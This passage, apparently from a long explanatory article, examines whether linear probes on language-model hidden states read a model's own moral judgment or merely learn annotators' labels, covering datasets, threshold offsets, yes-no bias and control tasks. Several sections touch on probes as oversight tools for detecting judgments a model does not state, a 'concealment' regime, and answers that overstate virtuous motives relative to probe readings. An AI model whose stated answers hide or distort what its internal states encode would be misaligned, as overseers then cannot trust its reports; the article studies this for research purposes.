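# Supervised moral probes: reading a language model's judgment or learning the training labels

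## What a moral probe is and why its training labels raise a doubt

A moral probe is a small classifier that predicts human moral judgments from the internal activity of a language model. Researchers give a trained model short descriptions of conduct and record the numbers it computes while processing them. Without changing the model, they then fit the classifier to labels that people have given the same descriptions, such as "wrong" or "not wrong", and "reasonable" or "unreasonable". Sometimes the probe agrees with the human labels more often than the model's own answers do. The score alone can't show whether this is because the model encodes a moral judgment that its answers don't reflect, or because the classifier has learned the labels from whatever information in the model's activity helped predict them.

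### Hidden states and linear probes

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer revises every token's vector using the tokens before it. A token's vector after a given layer is called a hidden state, or activation. OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, has 16 layers, and each of its hidden states has 2,048 numbers. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into a score for every token that could come next.

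Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced the linear probe in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), as a tool for studying what the layers in the middle of a network contribute. The probe takes a hidden state h and computes

p(y = 1 | h) = σ(w·h + b)

Here y is the label (say 1 for "wrong" and 0 for "not wrong"), w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and b is a constant. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of hidden states, and the probe scores a scenario by how far its hidden state lies along that direction.

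Training adjusts w and b to lower the cross-entropy loss, which for a single example is −log p if the label is 1 and −log(1 − p) if the label is 0. If annotators labelled a scenario morally wrong (1), a probe output of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and an output of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30, so confident mistakes raise the loss most. *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models* (Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan, 2026) gives the usual reason for keeping the probe linear. A more powerful classifier might work out the answer itself, whereas a linear one can only weight and add the values already in the hidden state.

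Even a linear probe can memorise its training labels. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained one probe on OLMo-2 1B for each of six moral themes, such as care and fairness. Each probe had 2,049 adjustable numbers and 64 training sentences. With so few examples in so many dimensions, some w and b will nearly always fit the training labels perfectly, whatever those labels are. Researchers therefore set some items aside before training (the test split) and report the probe's score on those. Reblitz-Richardson trained each probe on 32 pairs of sentences and tested it on 8. Each pair matched a morally loaded sentence with a neutral one, so these probes detect whether a sentence has moral content. They do not predict whether the conduct it describes is wrong, which is harder and is the question here.

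The two common scores are accuracy and AUC. Accuracy is the share of test items on the correct side of a threshold, usually p = 0.5. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The two scores can differ widely. A probe that gives 0.60 to every wrong act and 0.55 to every acceptable one has an AUC of 1, but its accuracy on a balanced test set is only 50% because both values are above 0.5.

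### One scenario, two routes

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) gives the example "I fed my neighbor's dog the expired meat." Annotators might mark this action as morally wrong.

To apply the probe, the researcher runs the sentence through the model and takes the hidden states from a middle layer. Xu and colleagues use the hidden state at the final token, while Reblitz-Richardson averages over all tokens in the sentence. The probe multiplies that vector by w and adds b. If this gives 1.4, the probe assigns a probability of σ(1.4), or about 0.80, to the label "wrong".

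On the other route, the researcher asks. Alizadeh and colleagues put after the sentence the claim "What I did was clearly wrong", and then an unfinished line that the model must complete with "True" or "False". The text passes through every layer, and the model assigns a score to each of the two words. The higher one is the stated verdict. (The difference between the two scores, the answer margin, carries more information than the verdict does.)

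The probe's output and the model's verdict both come from the same frozen model, but the probe's output also depends on 2,049 parameters fitted to human moral labels. Nothing that produces the verdict was fitted to those labels for the comparison.

A model's stated verdict also depends on how the prompt is worded. In *An Evaluation of GPT-4 on the ETHICS Dataset* (2023), GPT-4 matched the labels on 95% of short everyday scenarios when the prompt asked about ethical acceptability, but on 78% when it asked whether the narrator did the right thing. A probe may therefore match the labels more often than the model's answers to one wording and less often than its answers to another.

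### The datasets

Most of the material below comes from three collections of labelled text. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a benchmark of more than 130,000 items in five subsets. Crowdworkers in the United States, Canada and Great Britain wrote most of the items, and other workers then relabelled them. The team discarded items the workers could not agree on.

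| Subset | What the label records | Example | Agreement needed to keep an item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | Whether the narrator clearly should not have done it | The neighbour's dog and the expired meat | 4 of 5 workers; for long Reddit posts, 95% of at least 100 votes |
| Justice | Whether a reason for unequal treatment, or a claim to deserve something, is reasonable | Deserving a new car from one's boss for cleaning her house daily | 4 of 5 workers |
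| Deontology | Whether an excuse or a supposed duty is reasonable | Asked to walk the dog, someone objects that the neighbours don't walk theirs | 4 of 5 workers |
| Virtue | Whether a trait fits the person described | Eric holds the lift door for a running man; is he "polite"? | 3 of 3 workers |
| Utilitarianism | Which of two scenarios is more pleasant for the person in it | Biting into a sour apple, or into a Tide pod | A majority of 7 workers |

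ETHICS uses its agreement rule to exclude dilemmas, so the labels record what these workers found obvious. The subsets also test rather different things. Ranking a sour apple above a mouthful of detergent, for example, takes knowledge of what people enjoy, and it is a stretch to call that ranking a moral judgment.

Hendrycks and colleagues also tried to keep the wording of test items from giving away their labels. Workers wrote many items in near-identical versions with opposite labels, and the team built a "Hard Test" split from items that two small language models tended to get wrong.

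Recent chat models do well on ETHICS without a probe. *ProMoral-Bench* (2026) reports scores of 94.6% for GPT-4.1 and 87.7% for DeepSeek-V3.1 with no examples in the prompt, which leaves little room for a probe to do better. There is more room with smaller models. Alizadeh and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B, before any training as an assistant, matched 65% of commonsense labels.

The Commonsense Norm Bank is much larger and more mixed. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) assembled its 1.7 million judgments in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* to train Delphi, a model that predicts how people would judge everyday conduct. For example, "helping a friend" is good, but "helping a friend spread fake news" is not. The team converted five existing datasets into a common format and kept the judgments crowdworkers had already given, so the labels reflect whatever those workers took the question to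 be. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) objects that many of those judgments are not moral. Its examples include Delphi's output that drinking soy milk is "bad" for someone with a soy allergy, which is medical advice, and that a Mormon shouldn't drink coffee, which is a religious rule.

*Moral Stories* (Emelin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2020) contains 12,000 stories of seven sentences each: a norm, a situation, an intention, a moral action and its consequence, and an immoral action and its consequence. In one story, the norm is that it is good to rescue an animal, and Jan wants a dog. Jan adopts from the county shelter in the moral version and buys from a puppy mill in the immoral one. A worker picked a norm and wrote one action to respect it and another to break it. The label records which of the two the worker was writing, not a vote on whether the action was wrong. A later validation round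 removed about 2,000 inadequate stories.

These sources overlap. According to *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022), Delphi's training data include short commonsense scenarios from ETHICS and the actions from Moral Stories. A probe trained on Norm Bank and tested on ETHICS may be tested on labels from the same workers who labeled its training data, and possibly on the same items.

### Three readings of a high score

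Suppose a probe gets 90% of held-out items right. At least three states of affairs would produce that number.

On the *judgment reading*, the model itself has judged that feeding the dog was wrong. It combines the relevant considerations into a verdict somewhere in its layers, and the probe reads that verdict from the hidden state.

On the *ingredients reading*, the model represents the morally relevant facts but never combines them into a judgment. The hidden state encodes that the meat has spoiled, that spoiled meat makes animals ill and that the dog belongs to somebody else, because a model needs all of these to predict text about dogs and meat. During training, the probe learns a weight for each fact because each tends to accompany the label "wrong". The weighted sum matches the annotators' judgments quite well, but the weights come from the labels and only the probe computes the sum.

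On the *cue reading*, the probe only detects words or patterns in the text that happen to track the label and that the hidden state preserves. To limit such cues, Emelin and colleagues told their workers to avoid charged words such as "assaulted" when writing actions, but they still found a strong cue in the consequence sentences. A classifier given both the action and its consequence was right about 99% of the time. Emelin and colleagues attributed this to the workers' habit of giving good actions happy endings and bad actions unhappy ones, so that detecting the mood of the ending was enough.

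Held-out items protect against memorising, but much less against ingredients and cues. The test items come from the same workers following the same instructions, so a habit that appears throughout the training split also appears throughout the test split.

It makes sense to speak of a model's moral judgment if the model combines moral considerations and its later layers use the result. If only the probe combines them, the judgment belongs to whoever supplied the labels. This distinction matters even though human moral judgment may also be a weighing of considerations, in which case a model that encodes them has much of what judgment requires. Belinkov's critical review, *Probing Classifiers* (2021), identifies the central limitation of the method as its ability to show that hidden states correlate with a property without showing that the model uses that property. Research on morality in language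 models has begun to treat these possibilities separately. *Decoded but Unused*, by Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz, distinguishes whether a probe can recover the moral framing of an event from whether that framing affects the model's verdict. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) examines whether the components that researchers label "moral" respond to moral content, to normative judgment or just to cue words.

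Nor is it enough to reply that the information must have been in the hidden state, or the probe could not have found it. It was in the text as well. The annotators had only the text, and they produced the labels from it. A vector that preserves most of what a sentence says will preserve most of what anyone needs to label it. How much of the remaining work the model has done is the open question, and *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) states the worry in general form: a high score may mean that the probe itself "learns the task". (Control tasks, which swap the real labels for random ones, are one attempt to measure this.)

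### Why the comparison is circular

The case for a hidden moral judgment usually rests on a gap. The probe matches the human labels on, say, 95% of items, the model's answers match them on 80%, and the 15 points between are supposed to be judgment that the model has and does not express. Written out, the gap is

(agreement of probe with labels) − (agreement of answers with labels)

Both terms in the comparison measure closeness to the annotators, and neither measures the model's own judgment, the thing in dispute. The comparison also favors the probe, because only the probe was trained on the annotators' labels.

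A probe can match the labels more often than the model's stated answers do, even when the model has no unstated judgments. Suppose a model forms a judgment on each of 100 test items and states every one faithfully. Its answers match the labels on 80. Of the 20 mismatches, 15 arise because the annotators counted imprudence as wrong, as with the soy milk, and the model does not. A probe trained on a few thousand labels from the same annotators can learn that convention and score 95, which is 15 points higher than the model's answers. Testing on held-out items does not rule this out, because their labels follow the same convention.

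The comparison is sound if the goal is to predict what these annotators would say, and the probe is the better choice for that. The comparison becomes circular only when the labels are used as a proxy for the model's own view. Avoiding this requires something other than the human labels, so some researchers train probes on the model's own choices.

Probes for factual knowledge face a milder version of the problem. *Inside-Out* (2025) reports "hidden knowledge" in three language models, where scores computed from the models' internals beat every score computed from their outputs in all 12 combinations of model and type of fact. Factual labels can be checked against the world, but moral labels can usually be checked only against more annotators, who may disagree. When Hendrycks and colleagues asked workers in India to relabel short commonsense items, the majority vote agreed with the original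 labels 93.9% of the time. The team suspected that many of the differences came from idioms and misunderstandings, but a probe trained on the original labels would still learn the original workers' answers on those items.

### What rides on the answer

Researchers already draw strong conclusions from internal measurements. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that language models are more than "stochastic parrots mimicking moral language" and encode moral concepts in a way "isomorphic to human judgment". *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) describes moral comprehension as broad and the decision to refuse as narrow, so that "the model knows more than its refusal uses". Its experiments, though, compare what a model does when it acts in a scenario with what the same model says is right when asked as an observer. This comparison can show that a model contradicts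 itself without using human labels to represent the model's view.

The clinical study *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports a 53-point gap "between what the model knows and what it does". A linear classifier on layer 23 of the model Qwen 2.5 7B separated hazardous medical cases from benign ones with an AUC of 98.2%, while the model's written output flagged 45.1% of the hazards. The difference between these figures has no clear meaning because they measure different things. AUC measures how well the classifier ranks cases, without setting a threshold, whereas 45.1% is a detection rate at whatever threshold the model's answers imply. A model that flagged every case would have a detection rate of 100%. There is also the separate question of what the classifier learned from its labels.

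If a model judges an act wrong but says otherwise, the fault lies between the judgment and the answer. Developers could try to repair that connection, and overseers could use the probe to find judgments that the model does not report. If the probe has instead fitted the labels, there is no such connection to repair, and the overseers have built a moral classifier that gives the verdicts of the crowdworkers who labelled its training data.

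## How a probe can outscore a model's answers without revealing hidden judgment

A probe can match human moral labels more often than the model's answers do for at least five reasons that don't involve hidden judgment. Researchers train the probe on hundreds or thousands of labels, while the prompt often contains none. Those labels reflect how strict the annotators were, which the prompt doesn't tell the model. The model may rank acts correctly but set the threshold between its two answers in the wrong place. It may write something that the scoring program can't read as either answer. The labels may also correlate with surface features of the text, which a probe can learn. Only experiments can show how much of a gap remains without these effects, and most measurements so far come from tests of logic and factual knowledge.

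### The answer margin

The answer margin is the model's score for one answer word, say "wrong", minus its score for the other, say "acceptable". Write h for the final hidden state and u for the difference between the two sets of weights that turn h into the scores. Then

m = u·h

and the stated verdict is "wrong" whenever m is above 0.

The probe's formula, w·h + b, has the same form, so a stated verdict is also the output of a linear classifier. The verdict's direction, u, comes from the model's own training, and its constant is zero. Researchers fit the probe's direction and constant to the annotators' labels, and they usually pick the layer that works best. Comparing the probe with the verdict therefore changes the direction, the constant and the layer at once. If most of the difference in accuracy comes from the constant, the model's own scores already separate wrong acts from acceptable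 ones, and only the cut-off is misplaced.

The threshold offset measures how far the threshold is misplaced, and equals the average margin over the test items divided by the margin's standard deviation, σ. At an offset of +4σ, nearly every item falls on the same side of zero and gets the same answer. If the test set has equal numbers of wrong and acceptable acts, accuracy is then about 50%, however well the margin ranks them. A high AUC with accuracy near 50% on such a test set therefore indicates a misplaced threshold.

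In an invented example, the choice of threshold accounts for almost all of a probe's advantage over a model's answers. Annotators have labelled 500 acts wrong and 500 acceptable. The model calls 490 of the wrong acts wrong, but also 300 of the acceptable ones, so it is right on 490 + 200 = 690 items, or 69%. A probe on the same model is right on 90%. Suppose the model's scores for "wrong" and "acceptable" stay the same, but the threshold is raised so that it answers "wrong" only when that score is higher by some fixed amount. It now calls 450 of the wrong acts and 60 of the acceptable ones wrong, so it is right on 450 + 440 = 890 items, or 89%. Raising the threshold closes 20 of the 21 points, so it would be a mistake to report the original gap as moral knowledge that the model has but doesn't express. The remaining point is ten items in a thousand, which could easily be chance.

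This model may have first called the 300 acceptable acts wrong because the prompt's format pushed it towards the word "wrong". Or it may apply a stricter standard than the annotators do, in which case the new threshold replaces the model's view with theirs rather than recovering it. Neither explanation involves a hidden judgment that agrees with the annotators.

### What the labels teach the probe

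Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, compared probes with models' own answers on factual questions, using two very old models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. Probes on GPT-J were 88.6% accurate on science questions, compared with 84.1% for the model's answers, and 71.0% accurate on true-or-false assertions, compared with 50.4%. They noted that this might not be surprising, since the probe trains on many examples and the model answers with none. They then fine-tuned GPT2-XL, training the model itself on labelled questions and answers to give it the same advantage. The fine-tuned model's answers were 6.9% more accurate than the probe on the science questions and 4.0% more accurate on the assertions. On a third set, of yes-or-no questions, the probe was still 1.7% more accurate.

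Liu and colleagues also compared the methods' confidence and found that much of the probes' lead came from better calibration. When a probe gave an answer a 70% probability, that answer was right about 70% of the time. If a model were hiding what it knows, one would expect many cases where the probe was confidently right and the model confidently wrong. Such cases were common only on the true-or-false assertions, and Liu and colleagues suspected that a better prompt would have changed that result.

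When the labels are moral, the probe also learns the annotators' conventions from the extra examples, including how bad an act must be to count as wrong. ETHICS reserves "wrong" for what the narrator *clearly* should not have done, so a minor discourtesy, such as taking the last biscuit without asking, may well not count. A model asked only whether the act was wrong isn't given this threshold and may apply a different one.

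Researchers can put the standard into the prompt. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) used an ETHICS prompt about whether "a normal (American) person" would find the narrator's actions acceptable. This tests more fairly how well the model predicts labels, but the answer becomes a forecast of other people's opinions. A model could judge an act wrong and still correctly answer that most Americans would find it acceptable.

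### Moral verdicts and the form of the question

Language models favour particular answers for reasons unrelated to a question's content. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether models tend to agree with whatever they are asked, as people do in surveys, and found that they lean towards "no". Rewording neutral A-or-B questions in English as yes-or-no questions raised the number of answers equivalent to B by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. A bias towards "no" makes a model look lenient when asked "Was this wrong?" and strict when asked "Was this acceptable?"

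Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that moral verdicts could shift when they renamed the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes experiments in which models showed a strong yes–no bias, even on fairly naturalistic dilemmas, and human participants did not. People seem less prone to this bias, so human labels would lack the distortion in the model's answers, and a probe trained on those labels would score higher because of the difference.

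Newer and larger models still have this bias. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) tested ten frontier models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families on twenty moral dilemmas, in 1.35 million trials. The questions varied whether the model had to approve or oppose a course of action, which answer came first, and whether the answers were "yes" and "no" or neutral labels. On a scale where 1 is the largest possible bias, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning had a bias of 0.70 towards the word "no" and a further 0.21 towards whichever option came last. GPT-5.6-Luna, with its reasoning effort set to none, had almost no net bias when Huang swapped "approve" for "oppose", but it still had a bias of 0.42 towards affirming the proposition in the question, whichever word stood for that.

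When Huang asked the same models to rate the same courses of action on numerical scales, their positions varied much less, by 0.10 to 0.21 across equivalent forms. So the models had fairly stable leanings that the two-word answers distorted. The distortion was greatest on dilemmas where a model's rating was close to a tie, and it disappeared where the rating clearly favored one side. ETHICS leaves out dilemmas, so the distortion should be smaller there for a model with firm leanings on everyday cases. It may not be smaller for small models, which take little compute to probe but often lack firm leanings.

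Some published moral scores look suspicious for this reason. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) asked models to pick the moral action from each pair in a sample of Moral Stories. GPT-5 was right 98.8% of the time, Llama-3.3-70B 74.8%, and Qwen2.5-72B 49.9%. A model of Qwen's size can presumably do better than chance at identifying which of two contrasting actions people approve of. Always choosing the same position would give about 50% if the moral action appears equally often in each. If a probe scored 80% on this model, it would beat the model's answers by 30 points, and the first thing to check would be the answer margin.

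### A test with exact labels

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, measured how much of a large gap comes from the threshold. They used logic, where the labels are not open to dispute. They wrote out 30 proof structures in each of 20 subject areas, which gave 600 problems. The model reads the premises and a candidate conclusion, then answers YES or NO on whether the conclusion follows. Each problem appears once with its true conclusion and once with a foil, a false conclusion that differs by a single edit, for a total of 1,200 trials. One edit, for example, swaps "application" and "module" in a sentence saying that the application builds and the module passes as tested.

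Each probe was trained on 29 structures and tested on the thirtieth, with each structure held out in turn, so a probe could not succeed by recognising a proof from its training data. For the smallest model, the layer was chosen by repeating this procedure within the 29 training structures.

Qwen3-0.6B answered YES on all 1,200 trials and had an accuracy of 50%. Its answer margin still ranked valid conclusions above foils with an AUC of 0.887, and a probe on its hidden states reached 0.964. Every margin was positive, and the average was 4.6 standard deviations above zero. The margins contained most of the information about which conclusions were valid, but the cut-off at zero discarded it by turning every margin into a YES.

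Villuri and colleagues then fitted a single new threshold for the margin on 29 structures at a time and applied it to the thirtieth. This raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. The probe's accuracy was 89.8%, so the threshold alone accounts for about 31 of the 40 points between the probe and the stated answers. They also reached 81% without labels by placing the threshold at the median margin, which works if one knows that half the conclusions are valid.

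| Qwen3 model | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form answers, accuracy | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Choice restricted to YES or NO, accuracy | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Margin with one fitted threshold, accuracy | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| Answer margin, AUC | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Probe, AUC | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe's lead over the margin, AUC (before rounding) | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

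Putting solved examples in the prompt had much the same effect as fitting the threshold. With four examples, the smallest model's offset fell from +4.64σ to +0.01σ and its accuracy rose to 81.9%, while the AUC of its margin barely changed (0.880 to 0.893, on slightly fewer trials). The examples mostly changed how often the model said NO. Letting it reason at length before answering raised accuracy further, to 90.2%, probably because the extra text let it work through more of the problem.

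The offset also explained most of the effect of prompt wording. Across 90 combinations of five models with different phrasings, meaningful answer words and option orders, accuracy fell steadily as the offset grew (a rank correlation of −0.93). Thirty further combinations used arbitrary letters, such as "B" for a valid conclusion and "A" for an invalid one. In one of these, the 4B model's margin had an AUC of 0.03, meaning that it almost always ranked invalid conclusions above valid ones, which changing the threshold cannot correct.

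At least at these sizes, the offset does not seem to come from the later stages of training, which reward agreeable answers. The 0.6B model already had an offset of +2.6σ before those stages, and the 4B model had almost none.

At 8B the threshold was fine, but the model wrote neither YES nor NO in 113 of its 1,200 free-form responses. Villuri and colleagues scored those as errors, which put its accuracy at 84.8%; on the remaining responses it was 93.7%. Moral evaluations also require a choice about how to score such responses. *Decomposed Trust* (2025) reports accuracy on ETHICS only for the scenarios in which the model gave a definitive answer. Counting the other responses as wrong inflates a probe's advantage, because a probe always returns a number. Excluding them is fairer only if the same items are also excluded from the probe's score, and those items may well be the harder ones.

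### Miscalibration, concealment and absence

If a model's answers are at chance, comparing the margin with the probe shows what kind of failure it is. Villuri and colleagues distinguish three regimes. In miscalibration, the margin has a high AUC but the threshold is in the wrong place, so fitting a new threshold or providing a few solved examples will repair the answers. In concealment, the probe has a high AUC but the margin's is near 0.5. The hidden state contains information that doesn't affect the choice between the two answer words, so recovering it requires access to the model's internals. In absence, both the margin and the probe do badly, and a linear probe has nothing to recover.

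A second task tested whether the method would detect nothing when there was nothing to detect. An ant makes a series of moves on a grid, and the model judges a claim about where it ends up. Each false claim gives the true endpoint of another path, so the claim alone doesn't reveal whether it is true. On paths of four to six moves, which the 0.6B model could not follow, the margin reached only 0.538 and the probe 0.581. On paths of two or three moves, the margin reached 0.587 and the probe 0.704. The model always answered YES, so accuracy alone would not have distinguished the short paths from the long ones.

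On the logic problems, the small model's failure was mostly miscalibration, with a little concealment. Moral judgments may not divide up the same way. Villuri and colleagues used synthetic English tasks, no model above 8 billion parameters and no moral data, and they say the pattern is untested on natural tasks with noisy labels. The threshold also means something different for moral judgments. Half of the conclusions in the logic problems were invalid, so a model that accepted them all was wrong, but no comparable fact settles what proportion of everyday acts deserve the word "wrong".

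### Labels that follow the surface of the text

Many claims about hidden knowledge come from a different design, in which the model writes its own answer and a probe predicts whether it is correct. Villuri and colleagues also tested this design by asking models to write the conclusion themselves. They compared the probes with a classifier that used only ten features of the written answer, such as its length, format and completeness. When they counted an answer as correct if it shared enough keywords with the true one, the classifier scored an AUC of 0.870 on new problems and the probe scored 0.856.

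Keyword labels are flawed because they partly measure how an answer looks, so anything that preserves its appearance, including a hidden state, will predict them. When two frontier models judged correctness instead, the share of answers counted as correct fell from 15.7% to 5.5%. At 4B, the ten features then beat the probe, 0.947 to 0.818. The wrong answers were mostly fragments and half-finished conclusions, which are visible without a probe.

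Even in the YES-or-NO task, part of the probe's score came from how a conclusion sounded. With the premises removed, a probe still separated true conclusions from foils with an AUC of 0.817, compared with 0.962 when the premises were present. Negated sentences were easiest to classify without the premises (0.933). When the foil used the same words with the roles swapped, the AUC was only 0.592 without the premises but 0.915 with them, so the probe must have been using something about the logic in those cases.

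Moral datasets have tells of their own, like the happy endings that workers gave to good actions in Moral Stories. A cue like that widens the gap between probe and answers because only one side has a reason to use it. A model that answers whether an act was wrong has no particular reason to consult the mood of the last sentence, whereas a probe will use it if it predicts the labels. *Rule vs.Consequence* (2026) trained probes to tell rule-based moral reasoning from reasoning about consequences, and on a test set cleaned of giveaway wording the probe scored 0.594, no better than a hand-written keyword detector. (Classifiers that see only word counts put a number on how far such cues go.)

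### Evidence that some of the gap is real

On the logic problems, the probe had a higher AUC than the margin at every model size where Villuri and colleagues fitted probes. The choice of threshold can't explain this, because AUC doesn't depend on one. At 8B the lead was 0.008, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.0001 to 0.0189, which barely excludes zero. At 4B the probe was right on 63.4% of the 82 trials that the model got wrong. But the overall accuracies, 95.0% for the probe and 93.2% for the model, imply that the probe also missed about 30 trials that the model got right, so it wasn't simply correcting the model's errors. The probe had still been fitted to more than a thousand labels, while the margin's direction had been fitted to none.

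The gap in *Inside-Out* is much larger. The paper uses factual questions, such as who wrote a book or which company makes a product, and pairs correct answers to each question with incorrect ones. For each question, it measures the share of pairs in which a scoring method ranks the correct answer higher. On average, this share is 40% higher in relative terms for a linear probe than for the best method based on the model's outputs. The relative gap is 57% for Gemma-2-9B and 14% for Llama-3-8B. Because the method only ranks answers to the same question, a general lean towards "correct" or "incorrect" cancels out.

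One question asks which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. When the researchers asked Gemma whether each candidate answer was correct, it gave "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" the same probability, 0.98. The probe ranked both Volvo answers above all the BMW answers. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

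The probe had trained on 2,000 other questions, but a label for who wrote one novel doesn't help it predict who makes a bus, so any information it uses about the bus must come from the model. Moral labels are different because whether annotators excused one petty discourtesy is a good guide to whether they will excuse the next. *Inside-Out* is good evidence that hidden states can carry more information than a model's outputs do, but its defence against label fitting doesn't transfer to ethics. The probe also had some advantage in supervision, since the best output score came from asking the model, without examples, whether an answer was correct.

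*Claim Laundering* (2026) compares probes with a model's answers on more equal terms. The models judged whether an AI agent's last action, such as a tap on a phone screen, had taken effect. Linear probes on their hidden states reached AUCs of 0.74 to 0.79 on apps, tasks or goals the probes had not trained on, 0.16 to 0.24 above the model's own score. AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, and ten labelled phone episodes were enough for a probe to outscore the model, so neither the threshold nor a large number of labels explains the lead. But the probes transferred less well than these results suggest, since one trained on synthetic examples reached an AUC of only 0.63 on descriptions of real phone screens.

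The largest reported gap between probes and answers is also the easiest to explain without hidden judgment. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) sorted requests to an AI assistant by whether they need outside information, whether that information needs processing, and whether the request changes anything in the world. On 920 test requests, probes on four open models got all three right 92.5% to 94.8% of the time. When asked in words, the same models got all three right 54% to 69% of the time.

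The probes learned from 1,600 labelled requests, while the prompt gave the model only definitions and four examples. Classifiers that saw only the text of the requests scored 83% to 86%. One of them used word counts and no language model, so its accuracy can't have come from a model's hidden judgment. For Llama 3.1 8B, the best text classifier accounts for 18 of the 26 points by which the probe beat the model's answers. The probe's lead also depended on how easily a prompt could convey the labelling rule. It was 1.2 points on whether a request changes the world, which was labelled by the request's literal verb, so "find a hotel" never counted as a booking. The lead grew to 18.5 points on whether information must come from outside, where the rule is vaguer.

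On requests with misleading wording, the probes scored higher than the text classifiers (58% to 62%, against 36% to 39%), so they were using more than the vocabulary. Choo and colleagues compared the probes with the models' stated answers only on the main test set. They acknowledge that the probe and the prompt have different kinds of access to the model, and that other prompts or further training might elicit the same labels.

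In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, Wu and Shi (2026) studied a task closer to moral judgment, in which Gemma 4 12B attributes motives to a doctor who reports a colleague's fraud. They avoided the threshold problem by reading the probe and the model's rating at the same token and putting both on a common scale, where 1 is the average for short texts that state the motive outright and 0 is the average for texts that state its opposite. For self-interest and intent to harm, the probe and the rating did not differ detectably, whether the doctor reported within the clinic or to the authorities. For duty, the probe read 0.69 and the rating 1.18 when he reported within the clinic. The model's answers overstated good motives relative to the probe, and there was no sign that the model withheld suspicions about the doctor.

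This also depends on what the probes can detect, and a gap in either direction between a probe's reading and the model's answer can be a fault in the probe. When Wu and Shi added a sentence about a rivalry between the two doctors, the model's rating of self-interest rose by 0.50 and the probe's reading by only 0.03. The probes had been trained on texts that state the motive, and this one seems to have missed a motive that the text only implied.

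### A fair comparison

A fairer comparison would use the same labels for the probe and the model's answers, correct the threshold, and explain the task in the prompt.

1. Give both sides the same labelled examples. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) did this with ETHICS scenarios, putting between 0 and 499 labelled examples in the model's prompt and training a probe on matching numbers. (The labels there came from another probe, not from people, but the design carries over.) If the labels are too many for a prompt, fine-tuning the model on them is the alternative.
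2. Record the answer margin and fit one threshold to it on the training items. On a balanced test set the median will do. *Overthinking the Truth* (2023) scores two-way tasks in this way, counting an answer as right if the correct label's probability is above its median over the dataset. The median does assume that one knows how many of the acts the annotators condemned.
3. Write a few-shot prompt, meaning one that includes some solved examples, and have it state the annotators' standard. Try several wordings and choose among them on the training items, just as one chooses the probe's layer.
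4. Score both sides on the same test items with the same measure, AUC against AUC or accuracy against accuracy, and report a confidence interval for the difference.

When the labels are moral verdicts, fine-tuning teaches the model the annotators' conventions, so its answers are no longer evidence of what it would have judged before. Fitting a threshold to the labels causes the same problem to a lesser degree. These steps make the comparison fair because both the probe and the model's answers then predict the annotators' verdicts. If the probe still scores higher, the model's hidden states contain information that helps predict the labels and that its answers don't reflect. That information could be a moral judgment, or only the separate facts needed to make one.

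## Control tasks and selectivity

Even when a probe wins a fair comparison, part of its accuracy may come from memorising which words go with which labels. Control tasks measure how well a probe can do that. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced them in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* for grammar, where the right labels are rarely in dispute. They trained the same kind of probe twice on the same hidden states, first with the real labels and then with random ones that it could get right only by memorising, and subtracted the second accuracy from the first.

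### Random labels that stay fixed

Their main task was part-of-speech tagging, which assigns each word in a sentence one of 45 tags, such as "singular noun" or "adjective". The control task used the same sentences and tags.

1. Draw a random tag for every word type, meaning every distinct word in the vocabulary. Common tags come up more often in the draw, so the random labels have about the same proportions as the real ones.
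2. Give that tag to every occurrence of the word, whatever the sentence. If "run" draws "adjective", it counts as an adjective in "a long run" and in "they run".
3. Train the probe on these labels, with the same hidden states and the same settings as before.
4. Subtract one accuracy from the other:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The tags are random, so the language model can't have learned them during its own training. The probe can learn them because each word always has the same tag. It identifies the word from its hidden state and outputs the tag it memorized for that word. For words missing from the probe's training set, it can only guess. Control accuracy therefore can't exceed the share of test words that also appear in that training set, plus the share guessed correctly from the rest.

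In the second task, dependency edge prediction, the probe has to find each word's grammatical parent, such as the verb that a noun is the subject of. The answer is a position in the sentence, so the control task can't use random tags. It randomly assigns each word type one of three rules: always choose the word itself, the first word in the sentence, or the last.

Hewitt's accompanying blog post, *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, uses the term "probe confounder problem" for the underlying worry that a probe can combine unrelated signals to reproduce whatever distinction is in its labels. Similarly, a camera's images contain everything a classifier needs to recognise objects, but that doesn't mean the camera has learned to recognise them.

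### Linear and multilayer probes on ELMo

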